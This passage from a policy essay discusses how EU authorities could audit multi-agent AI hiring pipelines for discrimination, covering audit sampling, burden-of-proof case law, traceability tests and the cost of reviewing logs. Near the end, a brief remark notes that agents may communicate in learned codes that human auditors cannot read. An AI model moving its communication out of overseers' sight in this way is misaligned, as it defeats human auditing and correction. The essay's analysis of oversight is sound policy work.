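One remaining practical problem is that the authority has to know how many violations its examiners miss. It could estimate this by giving them pipelines with deliberately inserted faults, but research on failed agent runs suggests that inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. The authority could therefore overestimate how many violations its examiners catch, in which case it would do too few audits.

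The authority also needs a list of employers to sample from, and private employers in the EU generally won't have to register the systems they use. It could ask every registered hiring vendor for a list of its customers and sample from the combined list. An employer that uses three vendors would appear three times, so the authority would have to remove the duplicates or give that employer's result a third of the weight.

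### Making the company prove its case

The remaining proposal would require companies to prove that they can trace a pipeline's decisions before they use it for hiring or other high-risk purposes. An authority could then penalize a company for a missing record without having to show that its shortlist of candidates was unfair. This would fix the stages at which examiners find a fault and authorities impose a sanction.

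Once its high-risk duties start, the AI Act may effectively ban single agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways, as Nannini and colleagues argue. It is less clear that the ban would apply to a pipeline whose agents are each traceable but whose combined behaviour is not.

European discrimination law offers an older precedent. Workers at the Danish company Danfoss couldn't tell how their employer had set their wages. In 1989, the EU's highest court held in their case that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women earn less on average across a fairly large group, the employer has to prove that the system doesn't discriminate. A 2000 directive has a similar rule for age discrimination in hiring. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none.

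A rejected applicant rarely has such facts. The same court decided in 2012, in a case brought by Galina Meister, that applicants have no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything may count against the employer. An authority with access to the shortlists could find such facts more easily, and a gap like the one in the earlier benchmark example could be enough to require the employer to explain itself.

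When Chile shifted the burden of proof to multinationals, consultants got more work, but the tax the multinationals paid didn't clearly rise. Companies with hiring pipelines could similarly buy impressive documents that prove very little.

A claim that decisions are traceable is easier to check than a transfer price. An examiner could pick 20 rejected applicants at random and give the companies a week to show which agent rejected each one and on what information. If the companies can trace only 80% of their decisions, they have about a 1% chance of passing (0.8²⁰). A consultant could do little to improve those odds except help the companies keep better records.

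A deeper objection is that human recruiters often can't explain their decisions either. An employer that gives up an untraceable pipeline may go back to a manager who glances at each CV for ten seconds and writes nothing down, which could leave applicants worse off. This is a good reason to set a reasonable standard, such as a record of the stage at which each applicant dropped out and what information the agent had, instead of requiring a full explanation of the model's reasoning. It's a weaker reason to have no standard, because one flawed pipeline can reject people at hundreds of employers, while a careless manager affects applicants at only one.

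### Small firms and records that nobody reads

Most of these duties cost about the same however many customers a company has. If an inventory and a logging system cost €50,000 a year, a vendor with ten customers pays €5,000 per customer, and one with 1,000 customers pays €50. Small vendors might leave the market or sell to a larger vendor. Examiners would then deal with fewer companies, but employers would have less choice and a fault at one vendor would affect more people.

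It would make more sense to base the duties on how many people a pipeline assesses than on the size of the firm. Exempting small firms would be a mistake, because two people can assemble a pipeline from rented agents. A firm that screens 50 applicants a year could keep a one-page inventory, while one that screens 50,000 would need the full set of records, even if it had only two employees.

The time needed to read the records is easier to overlook. Suppose 10,000 people enter the pipeline and each of the three agents logs 20 steps per person. That makes 600,000 entries, and a person spending ten seconds on each would need almost 1,700 hours. New York's reviewers missed problems in much shorter documents.

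People who approve agents' actions can also be given too much to review. IMDA advises against giving them long logs or raw data, and NIST warns that people who get too many requests will click "allow" without thinking. Software can do much of the reading, but Nugteren says agents may increasingly communicate in learned codes instead of ordinary text. Even a complete log of such messages might be useless to a human auditor.

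Authorities would do better to ask first for the few records they are sure to use. They could ask for one line per applicant for each agent, showing whether the applicant passed that stage, which comes to at most 30,000 lines in this example. With the applicants' ages, an examiner could calculate each agent's impact ratio in an afternoon and ask for detailed logs only where the ratio looked bad.
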